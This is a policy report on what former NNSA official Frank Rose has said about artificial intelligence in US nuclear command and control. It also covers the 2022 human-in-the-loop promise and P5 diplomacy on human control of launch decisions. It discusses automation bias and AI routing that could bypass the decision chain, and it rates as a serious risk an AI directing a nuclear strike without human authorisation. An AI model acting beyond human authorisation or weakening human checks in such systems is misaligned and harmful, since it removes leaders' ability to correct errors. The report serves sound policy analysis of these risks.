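# Frank A. Rose on artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control

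## Frank Rose's career and the systems he is talking about

Frank A. Rose is an American arms control and defence official. He was Assistant Secretary of State for Arms Control from 2014 to 2017 and second in command of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that builds and maintains US nuclear warheads, from 2021 to 2024. Since leaving government he has written briefly about artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which leaders learn of an attack, decide what to do and send orders to nuclear forces.

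The use of AI in NC3 is a current issue because the United States is rebuilding the network. By one estimate it has about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of them Cold War designs. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office figure of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising it between 2025 and 2034. Engineers who replace the old computers have to choose software for the new ones, and AI is now an option.

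### Rose's posts, and what the NNSA does

Rose spent most of his career on missile defence and space. According to his curriculum vitae, *Work History*, while at the Pentagon between 2001 and 2005 he worked with British and Danish officials on upgrading the early-warning radars at Fylingdales in England and Thule in Greenland, so that they could also help defend US territory against missiles. After a few years on the staff of two House committees, he joined the State Department in 2009, where he negotiated agreements to base missile defences in Poland, Romania and Turkey. (His official biography, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Frank Rose*, mentions only the 2011 agreement with Romania, for which it names him as lead US negotiator.) He also opened talks on space security with several governments, including Russia's and China's.

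He then served as Assistant Secretary and spent a few months at the Aerospace Corporation. From 2018 to 2021 he co-directed a centre on security and technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where his research subjects included the effect of AI on warfare. His degrees are in history and war studies, so he knows the systems as a negotiator and manager rather than as an engineer.

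The NNSA does not run NC3, although Rose's post there sounds closer to the subject than his other posts. According to the summary that the Los Alamos Daily Post printed when he took office, the agency maintains the warhead stockpile, works against nuclear dangers abroad, supplies the Navy with nuclear propulsion and responds to radiological emergencies. It also oversees the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. In 2018, Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis made the head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command for nuclear operations, the single operational commander for NC3.

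Rose's written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee before his confirmation, *Advance Policy Questions for Mr. Frank A. Rose*, fit this division of labour. He expected to be the "alter ego" of the NNSA's administrator and to concentrate on internal management and the budget. His only comment on his dealings with the commander of STRATCOM was that he would represent the administrator's priorities. His CV does list artificial intelligence, deterrence policy and liaison with military commands among his areas of focus at the agency. So Rose has dealt with the radars at one end of the NC3 system and the warheads at the other, but none of his posts made him responsible for the parts in between.

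Rose has run Chevalier Strategic Advisors since July 2024. The firm sells advice on subjects including nuclear modernisation, missile defence and new military technology, so he has a commercial interest in the field he comments on.

### From a launch to an order

In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) follows an imagined Russian first strike from the first sensor readings to the launch crews. An intercontinental missile may give 15 to 30 minutes of warning, while a regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapon may give only a few. If the president wants to respond before the warheads land, every later step has to fit within that time. The United States deliberately leaves it unclear whether it would launch on warning, after the first detonations or after riding out the whole attack. The case for faster software is much weaker if the plan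 is to ride out the attack.

Infrared sensors in orbit detect the heat of a rocket plume, and radars on the ground then track the missile. Computers have helped with this from the start. In the 1950s engineers built the SAGE air-defence network around large machines that processed radar data. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System automatically filtered clutter from radar returns, and by the 1970s software for warning satellites matched infrared signatures to separate missile plumes from background. This automation is mostly rule-based. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes how engineers specify conditions, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path, and the system raises an alert when the data cross a preset threshold.

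In machine learning, by contrast, engineers give a program a large number of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit them. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and often nobody can read it. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators have fewer false tracks to deal with. Software could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, an idea from a 2021 study co-written by Jill Hruby, Rose's superior at the NNSA. Or it could search sensor readings for signs of a faulty sensor, which may be the most useful of these jobs, since technical failures caused several past false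 alarms. A weakness of any such classifier is that its makers can train it on test flights and space launches but not on a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one.

**Assessment.** Operators receive these reports through the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, which collates satellite and radar data. US practice requires two independent sources that rely on different physics, typically infrared and radar. Sunlight that causes a false reading in a heat sensor is unlikely to do the same to a radar. AI could merge many streams of data into one picture faster than analysts can. Hays rightly warns that automated speed can bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first indication. An operator who gets a single blended confidence score, without the two readings behind it, can no longer check one against the other. Agahi also points out that software may be good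 at detecting a launch and still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

**Conference.** If the warning still seems credible, officers at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and their counterparts elsewhere confer over secure lines. They first assess the warning data, then move to a missile attack conference if the evidence grows stronger. Participants in this series of conferences include the president, the Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and STRATCOM. Officers stopped a false alarm at this stage in 1979, when a training tape at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, produced a false warning of attack. They held a threat assessment conference but did not go on to a missile attack conference. Hays thinks that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so leave time for longer discussions among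 more people. This is probably the best argument for using AI here, but it depends on officials using the extra time for discussion.

**Decision.** Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans and communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes on a card known as the "biscuit". STRATCOM supplies the options, some from standing plans and some that planners adapt to the crisis. Decision-support software, which sorts, summarises or recommends but leaves the choice to a person, could rank these options or simulate an adversary's reactions. General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, said in November 2024 that he would rather promise a president options in "a couple of minutes" than in "a couple of hours", according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear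 Arsenal* (2025). He was talking about planning and the status of forces, and he ruled out letting a machine make the decision.

Language models, the machine-learning systems behind chatbots, make this kind of help easier to imagine. Developers train them on huge amounts of text, and they can turn a pile of reports into a summary or draft plan within seconds. They can also produce a fluent but wrong recommendation, and a president with ten minutes to decide has few ways to check it.

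The Command Center, working with STRATCOM, turns the president's decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code. It goes out simultaneously by radio, satellite link and very-low-frequency transmissions that reach submerged submarines. Pre-programmed software already composes these messages once a human has decided. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wants AI to pick the route too, because an operator could not work out which of many paths an enemy had compromised. Hays rates such rerouting as a medium risk where it could inadvertently bypass key parts of the decision chain.

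**Action by the crews.** Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two authorised people must each confirm and act. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but nobody can disable a land-based missile once it has left its silo. Most US weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that open only on an authorised code. Some of these locks are inside the warheads, so this step is the closest to the work of Rose's old agency. AI could look for anomalies in the authentication process, but the locks are meant to slow things down and allow a last human check, and software tuned for speed would work against that.

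### What the United States is known to use

Rule-based automation is already used throughout nuclear command and control. Saltini and colleagues list software that characterises threats, tracks the readiness of forces, presents options to commanders and composes messages, none of which can order a launch. There is less public evidence of machine learning. Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that STRATCOM intended to use it "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". In January 2026 Hays reported that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to integrate AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3.

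Saltini and colleagues go further and think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already under way. They base this partly on work at the NNSA. OpenAI has arranged for researchers at the agency's three laboratories to test its reasoning models, and Anthropic began a classified collaboration with the agency in April 2024, the month Rose left, to evaluate the performance and risks of its Claude model in the nuclear domain. But those laboratories work on warheads and proliferation, so a language model at Los Alamos is weak evidence about the software in a warning centre. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that their other evidence is mostly inference too, because large parts of the system are classified. For example, they expect one naval data link to incorporate AI but note that its manufacturer does not explicitly mention AI.

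In September 2026, the Pentagon gave a firmer sign of where it is heading. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, issued a solicitation called *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* for AI that merges video, satellite imagery, radar data and intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. New data should reach the display within five seconds, and ideally within two. The office wants alerts that can serve an analyst who works through them, a person who only supervises, or "automated workflows".

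Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes the aim as cutting through the confusion of missile defence, which is a different job from nuclear command. But the Congressional Research Service notes that some warning and tracking radars are part of both, so software the Pentagon buys for one could end up feeding into the other. Outsiders have no good way to check whether this happens, because the directives under which the Pentagon certifies NC3 equipment are classified.

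### What "human in the loop" can mean

A system has a human in the loop for an action if it cannot complete that action until a person takes a required step. A human *on* the loop has a weaker role, because the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. Both terms apply to a particular action, which officials often don't specify.

Air Force Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara gave the narrow version at a 2025 symposium that TWZ covered, saying that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use the weapon. The Pentagon could keep this promise and still let software dismiss a radar track as a false alarm, write the threat summary and rank the president's options. The wider version also requires a person at the steps that inform the decision. The Biden administration chose wording of this kind in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's published statement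 of nuclear policy.

The wider version is hard to carry out. Neuman told the same symposium that NC3 needs a human in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, and if the data is corrupted, there is no way to know whether the output is sound. A person looking at the same data couldn't know either, so to be a real check, that person would need a separate source of information and time to consult it. But Neuman's case for AI routing was that the operator could not judge which path was safe, so a human who had to approve each route would be unable to assess it.

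Good information does not remove the problem, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. Hays draws on a study of this bias in air and missile defence when he discusses the USS *Vincennes*, a US cruiser with the computerised Aegis combat system, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Hays himself emphasises that automated speed can shrink the time for a decision until nobody can deliberate meaningfully.

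The bias would probably be worst with software that is nearly always right. An officer who has watched a program dismiss a thousand false tracks has good reason to trust it on the next track, and little practice in overruling it. Hays gives his highest risk rating both to AI advice that people treat as authoritative under time pressure in a crisis and to a nuclear strike that AI directs without human authorisation.

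## What Rose has said about AI and nuclear decisions

Rose has said very little about AI in nuclear command and control. His fullest comment is one paragraph in a 2025 article. He does not say in his own words that a human must control the decision to launch, either in that article or in the speeches he gave as an official in 2023 and 2024. He has written much more about how the nuclear powers should negotiate, and the paragraph on AI makes most sense as part of that argument.

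### Speeches at the NNSA

In June 2018, before he joined the agency, Rose testified to a House subcommittee as a Brookings scholar at a hearing called *Russian and Chinese Nuclear Arsenals*. By his own later account, he argued that the United States needed a credible nuclear deterrent and should also pay attention to anti-satellite weapons, offensive cyber operations and other emerging technologies.

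In his years at the NNSA, Rose came closest to addressing NC3 in a passage on hacking in his *Remarks for the Department of Energy Cyber Security Conference*, given in Minneapolis on 10 May 2023. He warned that an intrusion into early-warning satellites or command networks, whether American or an adversary's, "could be misperceived as the start of a preemptive attack" and set off a disastrous escalation, even if the intrusion was unintentional. A spy who breaks into a warning network only to copy data may look much like a saboteur who is about to switch it off, and the defenders may have only minutes to tell which they have found.

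On 15 June Rose spoke to a conference for the next generation of nuclear specialists at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the home of STRATCOM. His *Remarks to CSIS-Project on Nuclear Issues Summer Conference* cited the Nuclear Posture Review (NPR) for its aim of reducing the role of nuclear weapons and called the immediate prospects for a "tripolar" stability framework with Russia and China dim. He did not raise AI in NC3, though this audience had more reason to care about it than any other he addressed in this period, since STRATCOM's commander is responsible for the NC3 network.

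Rose came closer to discussing trust in software on 6 September, in *Remarks to the DOD-NNSA Software Assurance Community of Practice*, a group of specialists who look for flaws and sabotage in the code behind nuclear weapons. He quoted the NPR's goals for US nuclear forces, which are to deter attack, reassure allies and achieve US objectives if deterrence fails. He argued that the US could meet these goals only if the president had full confidence in the stockpile. He said an adversary could damage that confidence in a crisis by attacking the agency's suppliers, without attacking the forces themselves, and that the risk was growing as new warhead programmes brought digital components into the stockpile. He also described classified indicators of malicious features and exercises in finding hidden malware.

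That kind of checking is meant to find something a person has planted in code. It would help less with a machine-learning model, whose faults usually come from its training. Rose did not make this point.

Later that month, on 22 September, Rose addressed the NNSA's liaison officers at military commands. His *Remarks to the DOE/NNSA Combatant Command/Interagency Liaison On-Site Meeting* cited the NPR only on nuclear terrorism. Like the Minneapolis and software speeches, the remarks mentioned an autonomous weapon, Russia's nuclear torpedo, which Rose listed among Russia's "exotic" systems. He used it as evidence that Russia was modernising quickly, but did not comment on whether a nuclear weapon should be autonomous.

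Rose made his one explicit reference to AI on 13 March 2024, when he returned to Brookings for a public event on deterrence. It appears in the transcript, Brookings' *Delivering on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), but not in his prepared text, *Remarks at The Brookings Institution*. When the moderator asked about the agency's sites, Rose praised the national laboratories as being "at the forefront of the research" in several emerging technologies, including AI. He did not connect AI to warning or launch decisions.

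Rose ended the speech by describing what the United States could do while Russia and China would not negotiate. He thought major agreements unlikely in the near term, but he expected arms control to return with "new actors, emerging technologies, and new experts". To prepare, the NNSA had set up an Arms Control Advancement Initiative, which would fund research on monitoring and verification, more work with other countries and training for new specialists. It would also create a site at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles US warheads, where engineers could test verification equipment on warheads or realistic substitutes. All of this would help inspectors examine physical objects, but it would do little to help a government find out whether another country's warning centre relied on a language model.

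He was gloomier during the questions. He said the administration was trying to talk to Russia about reducing risks, but Moscow rejected every attempt because of the war in Ukraine. During the Cold War, the two sides had kept talking through many other wars.

The next day he gave *Remarks at the Joint Civil & DOD CBRN Symposium* to emergency responders and military specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear threats. He again quoted the NPR on the role of nuclear weapons and on terrorism. He cited the review at five of six appearances, but did not mention its promise to keep a human in the loop at any of them. He also did not discuss the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, as a group. His silence on the promise is weak evidence of his opinion of it, because his agency did not run NC3 and most of these audiences had come to hear about something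 else.

Rose gave all six speeches as a government official, and large parts of them are stock text. Every one contains the same complaint that Beijing has shown no interest in the talks expected of a responsible nuclear power. The speeches are a good guide to the Biden administration's position but not to Rose's private views. In March 2024, for example, he said the new B61-13 bomb would not increase the number of weapons in the stockpile. About a year later, out of office, he wrote that the United States might have to build up its nuclear arsenal.

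### The 2025 framework

That phrase comes from *The Future of Arms Control*, which Rose published in 2025 in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. He is clearly speaking for himself here. He faults President Obama, under whom he served, for concentrating on further reductions as threats grew. He says President Trump tried to tear down the existing agreements without a credible plan for what should follow, and that the Biden administration, in which he also served, missed the chance for a fundamental reassessment.

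Rose wants any new framework to protect the United States from strategic attack, strengthen deterrence, defend allies from coercion or aggression, and prevent miscalculation that could lead to accidental or unintended war. AI in NC3 most directly affects the risk of miscalculation, but it also affects deterrence, and the two aims can conflict. Software that lets a president respond within minutes may make the threat of retaliation more believable, but it may also leave less time to discover that a warning is false. Rose does not rank the aims, so his list doesn't establish which should take priority in such a case.

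Rose argues that talks should be trilateral because the United States cannot accept limits shared only with Russia while China builds freely. He cites estimates that China will have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030 and as many as 1,500 by 2035. His plan does not include Britain and France, so a promise about AI from all of the P5 would require broader talks than he describes.

He also prefers political agreements, which are commitments between states that are not legally binding, to treaties, because domestic gridlock makes new treaties unlikely and technology changes too fast for them. He concedes that political agreements can be harder to enforce, but they are easier to put into effect and revise. This argument is stronger for software than for missiles, because a limit on launchers can stay useful for a decade, while a detailed rule about machine learning might be out of date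 before a legislature had voted on it.

Rose's examples of successful non-binding arrangements support him less well:

- the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which members coordinate controls on their exports
- the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 declaration on security and cooperation in Europe
- the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he counts as a success up to the US withdrawal

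The export regimes concern what countries sell to others, which is very different from how a nuclear power runs its own command system. The Iran deal shows how quickly a new president can abandon a political agreement. Rose acknowledges the withdrawal but doesn't discuss what it implies for his proposal.

Rose would put reducing the risk of miscalculation, escalation or accidental use ahead of cutting warheads, though cuts may still be worthwhile. His example is a limit on heavy land-based missiles with several independently targeted warheads. One incoming warhead can destroy such a missile and all its warheads, so its owner has a strong reason to launch before the attack arrives. That puts pressure on the people who assess warnings, and a limit on these missiles would relieve some of it, whatever software those people use. This is probably the most useful of Rose's proposals for nuclear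 decision-making, although he doesn't present it as a measure about AI.

Missile defence gets more space in the article than AI does. Rose finds it hard to imagine progress with Russia and China unless the United States is willing to discuss Golden Dome, Trump's planned national missile shield. He suggests that Washington could ban or limit space-based interceptors in return for concessions, and he thinks Trump has the political strength at home to make such a deal if he wants one. The suggestion is notable because Rose spent years negotiating missile defence sites and has also written an article for Breaking Defense on how to make Golden Dome succeed. He doesn't mention the link between space-based interceptors and automation. Their main purpose is to hit missiles in the first few minutes of flight, when a person has very little time to approve a shot.

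### AI and the fear of being blinded

In his 2025 article, Rose writes that AI, cyber capabilities and space systems do not replace nuclear weapons, but increasingly "shape the context in which nuclear decisions are made". The claim is modest and fairly easy to defend. AI cannot threaten a country with the destruction that a nuclear arsenal can, so a lead in AI would not let a government give up its deterrent. But AI can affect what a president believes about an attack, how many minutes remain to decide and which options are available.

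Elsewhere in the article, Rose goes further, writing that technologies like AI and cyber capabilities "can upend deterrence in real time". He does not explain how, and the closest he comes is a comparison with anti-satellite weapons. During the Cold War, he writes, governments worried less about the direct damage from attacks on satellites than about being left unable to detect incoming nuclear strikes. He thinks the same logic still holds.

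Destroying a warning satellite removes a government's earliest sign of a launch, so it has to wait for radar, which detects the missile later. The government also has to ask why someone destroyed the satellite. If the likeliest explanation is that an attack is coming, its leaders have a reason to disperse their forces, raise the alert level or even fire first. The other side sees these preparations and has to judge what they mean. The loss of the satellite kills nobody, and the harm comes from what frightened people decide to do. This is how Rose thinks a technology can matter to nuclear war without being a nuclear weapon, and his 2023 warning about hackers follows the same reasoning.

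The comparison works well when an adversary attacks the software. If a warning centre relies on a program to merge its sensor data, disabling that program could blind the centre even with every satellite still in orbit. The comparison works less well for the failures that worry most people who write about AI in NC3. Officers know when they have lost a satellite, but software that misreads the data may give them a clear, convincing picture that is wrong, and they will have no reason to look for another source. A country can cause this failure itself by buying a bad system. A promise between governments not to attack each other's satellites or computers would not prevent such errors, which would require rules about how each country uses AI in its own systems.

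Rose doesn't propose any such rules. In his article, he asks negotiators to consider how new technologies affect warning and command systems, but "without necessarily resolving every aspect of their potential use". There is a sensible case for this restraint. Negotiators who tried to cover every program in NC3 would have to agree on what counts as AI, and new software would probably arrive before they did. They could make more progress by focusing on a few dangerous uses.

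But he doesn't name the uses he would pick. A promise that only humans will decide to launch would fit his approach well, since it settles one question and leaves the others open. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch, according to Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Rose's article appeared the following year and recommends political agreements with China, but it does not mention this one. He may well support it, but his published words show only that he thinks AI in nuclear command belongs on the agenda.

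### New START and building up first

Rose did not return to AI in *The End of Treaty Nostalgia*, his article, also in Just Security, on the February 2026 expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces. The article disputes the common claim that the expiry left the major nuclear powers without a strategic arms agreement for the first time in 50 years. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 was meant to last five years. The United States never ratified its successor, SALT II, though both sides largely kept to its limits until 1986. The next binding treaty on strategic forces, START I, did not take effect until 1994.

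Rose supported New START and its five-year extension in 2021, but he thinks the treaty had decayed well before it ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never properly resumed, and Russia halted the required data exchanges in 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension and placed no limits on China. He now wants risk reduction, transparency, crisis communication and selective limits on forces. Crisis communication could matter a great deal if a faulty program raised an alarm, since calling the other capital might be the quickest way to check it independently. Rose doesn't make this connection, and the article doesn't discuss AI.

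His other recent work is mostly about different subjects. His columns for Defense One cover missile interceptors, defence reform, immigrant scientists and research funding. He and Franklin C. Miller argued in *President Trump should secure America's nuclear future by taking weapons out of DoE* that the nuclear arsenal is too important to leave inside the Department of Energy. In May 2026 he was a guest on the ANWA Deterrence Center's podcast, *NucleCast*. The episode's published summary covers arms control, NNSA reform and "emerging technologies", but doesn't mention AI. The previous week's episode, with a different guest, was about AI at the nuclear threshold.

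In both Just Security articles, Rose argues that Russia and China are unlikely to negotiate until the United States deploys new capabilities that impose costs on them, so it may have to "build up" before it can "build down". His model is the 1980s dispute over intermediate-range missiles in Europe. In the 2025 article, he recalls that the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate after it faced new deployments, and the talks produced the 1987 treaty that eliminated this class of missile.

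In the 2026 article, however, Rose attributes the success of the 1987 treaty to the end of the Cold War and to change inside the Soviet Union, and argues that treaties follow geopolitics. The two accounts are compatible if the deployments brought Moscow into negotiations and the political change produced the deal. In that case, a US build-up might get China to negotiate but not to agree to anything, and Rose offers no reason to expect a similar political change in Beijing.

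It is also unclear whether an agreement on AI must wait for progress on wider arms control. Rose expects little such progress soon, but he wants governments to start laying the groundwork now. A pledge about launch decisions removes no missiles, so it should need less leverage than a limit on warheads. Biden and Xi agreed on such a pledge while China was still refusing to negotiate over its arsenal. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from a diagnosis similar to Rose's, that rebuilding the old treaty system is unlikely to work with three nuclear "peers". But it suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have more potential than agreements on other nuclear or AI issues, and the centre has begun a project to find measures that both Beijing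 and Washington might accept.

Rose prefers political agreements, so he could take the same route. But the build-up could work against it if it includes faster software for warning and command. Russian and Chinese planners might speed up their own systems in response, and the risk of miscalculation that Rose wants to reduce would grow on all sides. He doesn't say whether the capabilities he would expand include AI in NC3.

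## The American promise of human control and the attempt to extend it to the P5

The promise of human control, which Rose left out of his speeches, is one sentence on page 13 of the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. It ends a paragraph on unintended escalation, in which the Pentagon explains that US land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert and that the president would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. US forces could launch during an attack, but the Pentagon does not rely on this because it expects enough of them to survive a first strike. It adds human control as a further safeguard. The promise does not mention AI, so it applies to a rule-based program from the 1970s as much as to a language model.

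### What the sentence covers

The promise applies "in all cases", with no exception for an attack that leaves only minutes to respond. This makes it demanding, because officers would have the most reason to let software skip a step when time is that short.

The Pentagon then promises to keep "a human 'in the loop'", a phrase the review does not define. A 2012 Pentagon definition covers weapons that need an operator to select and authorise their targets. That works for a drone, but it does not specify what an officer in a warning centre should do. Klare and Liang write in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) that in nuclear command the phrase has historically meant a person who can "verify and analyze the information" from the system, deal with its faults and make the launch decision. By that standard, an officer who only passes on a program's confidence score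 would not count as a human in the loop.

The promise requires a human for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decision, so it also covers steps before the launch order. Informing must include judging whether sensor readings show an attack and telling the president, and it probably includes drawing up options. Executing covers the order, its authentication and the launch itself. The promise allows software to compose launch messages, as long as a person has to approve each message before it goes out.

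The review promises human control over "critical" actions but doesn't list them, which leaves the Pentagon to decide which actions count. Software has filtered clutter out of radar returns for decades, and nobody could approve each deletion. If that filtering were critical, the United States would already have been breaking its promise when it published the review. The word must therefore exempt some automation, and a machine-learning program that discards suspected false tracks would be a borderline case.

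The promise covers decisions "by the President to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". It leaves out orders to disperse bombers, fire missile interceptors or strike a conventional target, any of which could push a crisis towards nuclear war. Read literally, the word "terminate" means that a program that stopped a nuclear strike on its own would also break the promise. That makes some sense, since an enemy who could trick such a program could disarm the United States.

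### Britain, France and the declaration of 2023

In January 2021, before the review, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) mentions the commission's report and surveys what each government has promised. In June 2022 Britain pledged to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. That pledge establishes who is in charge, but it would allow a great deal of automation below the prime minister.

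In August 2022 Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), committing to "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The Pentagon's review used nearly the same wording two months later, so Britain and France had already accepted the substance of the American promise when Washington made it national policy.

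The State Department tried to reach a wider group in 2023 with its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines. The February version included the nuclear clause from the joint paper, but the final version, from November, left it out. A year later, Klare and Liang still described the declaration as recommending a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, which is true only of the February text. The clause was most likely cut because most of the governments Washington wanted to sign had no nuclear weapons and little reason to argue about it. Countries that endorsed the final text did not endorse the nuclear promise by doing so, and Russia and China did not endorse the declaration.

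### The approach to Russia and China in 2024

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged Russia and China to match the British, French and American commitment, and said a statement by the whole P5 would be welcome. Later that month American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first dialogue on AI, but issued no joint statement. According to CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, they discussed the risks of the technology and how to govern it internationally.

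In July China ended its talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. In September officials at a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which Britain, France and the United States endorsed but China did not. According to Fortune (2024), nearly 100 countries took part in the summit, and the blueprint repeated the promise of human control over nuclear employment.

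But in November, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time China had joined the United States in such a statement. It is much narrower than the American promise of 2022:

- The Pentagon's sentence covers the actions that inform the decision and those that carry it out. The two presidents mentioned only the decision.
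- The Pentagon promised a human in the loop, which implies a required step by a person. "Human control" could mean no more than that a leader has the final say.

Under the Lima statement, software could merge the sensor data, report that an attack was under way and draw up three options, and a president could choose one of them four minutes later. This would break the American promise unless people had also checked the warning and the options. Shanahan's summary of the agreement is stronger than what the leaders said because it also covers carrying out a launch. Brookings points out that their declaration was not a formal agreement.

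The statement was still an achievement, because China had refused to sign a document containing much the same idea in Seoul two months earlier. China may have accepted the statement because a single sentence agreed with the American president committed it to less than the Seoul document, which had many other provisions. But China's reasons for avoiding the Seoul document are not public, and its embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond when reporters asked.

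### What Moscow and Beijing say for themselves

Russia prefers to make its own statements on human control. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that human control over AI-equipped weapons is an important constraint and that the person who decides to use force is responsible for it. It opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear definition in international law. In its national report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia wrote that human judgment has a "decisive role" wherever nuclear weapons are concerned, under strict oversight by the country's top leaders, according to an unofficial translation by the Arms Control Association.

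Russia has a point about definitions, since the Pentagon has not explained "critical" either. But the objection is also convenient for Moscow, because its own phrase, a "decisive role" for human judgment, is no better defined than the terms it rejects and commits it to even less. Russian officials could truthfully say that people play a decisive role even if software did most of the assessment of a warning.

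China talks about human control more readily, usually in relation to military AI as a whole. In a November 2025 white paper, it wrote that people must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons must be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, repeated the point in March 2026, in Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so he could also use the principle to criticise the United States.

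Beijing is much less willing to discuss its arsenal. In February 2026 SpaceWar reported China's usual argument that its forces are "not in the same league" as the largest ones and that three-way talks would be unfair. A promise of human control avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on how many warheads each side has. China would find the promise harder to accept if it came with inspections or detailed reports on its command system.

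### Why the P5 have no common text

All five governments have now said separately that humans must stay in control of nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, which are outside the P5, have made similar statements. The five have also shown that they can agree on joint language about nuclear weapons. In January 2022 they affirmed together that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a line that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985.

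A few weeks later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Washington broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow. That helps explain why only the three Western powers signed the paper on human control that August. China's withdrawal from bilateral talks in 2024 removed another channel for seeking agreement.

Officials from the five states have held informal consultations, known as the P5 process, since 2010, though infrequently and never at the level of heads of state. France chaired the latest round in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, and none of the governments has publicly described it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), France's foreign minister had proposed an agenda of strategic risks, a halt to producing fissile material, the nuclear test ban and a future security framework.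 AI could fit under strategic risks, but he did not name it. That same week, an American official accused China at a public United Nations event of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020, which is unlikely to have helped the talks.

The five countries also agree less than their statements suggest. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, drew on confidential discussions among experts from all five. The experts all supported keeping humans in the loop, but she found it unclear how far they meant the same thing by it. Their governments also differ in doctrine and civil-military relations, which affect where each would use AI. Saltini proposed that governments discuss human control in bilateral talks, while experts outside government work on practical ways to assure it.

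No government has publicly explained why the P5 lack a common text. The most likely explanation is that they could agree on a short sentence like the one from Lima, but have had few good occasions to do so and more urgent disputes to discuss when they met. A text as broad as the American promise would be harder to agree on, because Russia would object to its terms and each of the five would have to consider which parts of its own warning system the text covered.

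### The position in December 2026

The Trump administration has kept the promise. Its national report to the 2026 NPT conference commits to keeping a human in the loop, in all cases, "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. This still covers the steps before the order, but the report drops the words "all actions critical to", which could matter. The 2022 version requires a person at each critical action, while an official could argue that the new one requires only a person somewhere in the process. The administration may just have shortened the sentence, and the Arms Control Association treats the new wording as a reaffirmation.

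Congress has gone less far. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when officers carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. This gives human involvement in carrying out an order a basis in law, but the requirement does not cover the warning and advice that come before the order. "Should not" is also weak wording for a law. A bill that Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced in 2023 would have barred federal money for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it that session.

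France's report to the NPT conference, held in New York in the spring, referred to the joint paper of 2022. While delegates were still meeting, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) cited reports of an emerging consensus at the conference. In August, however, the Arms Control Association's survey found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions among the major nuclear powers about putting the principle of human control into practice.

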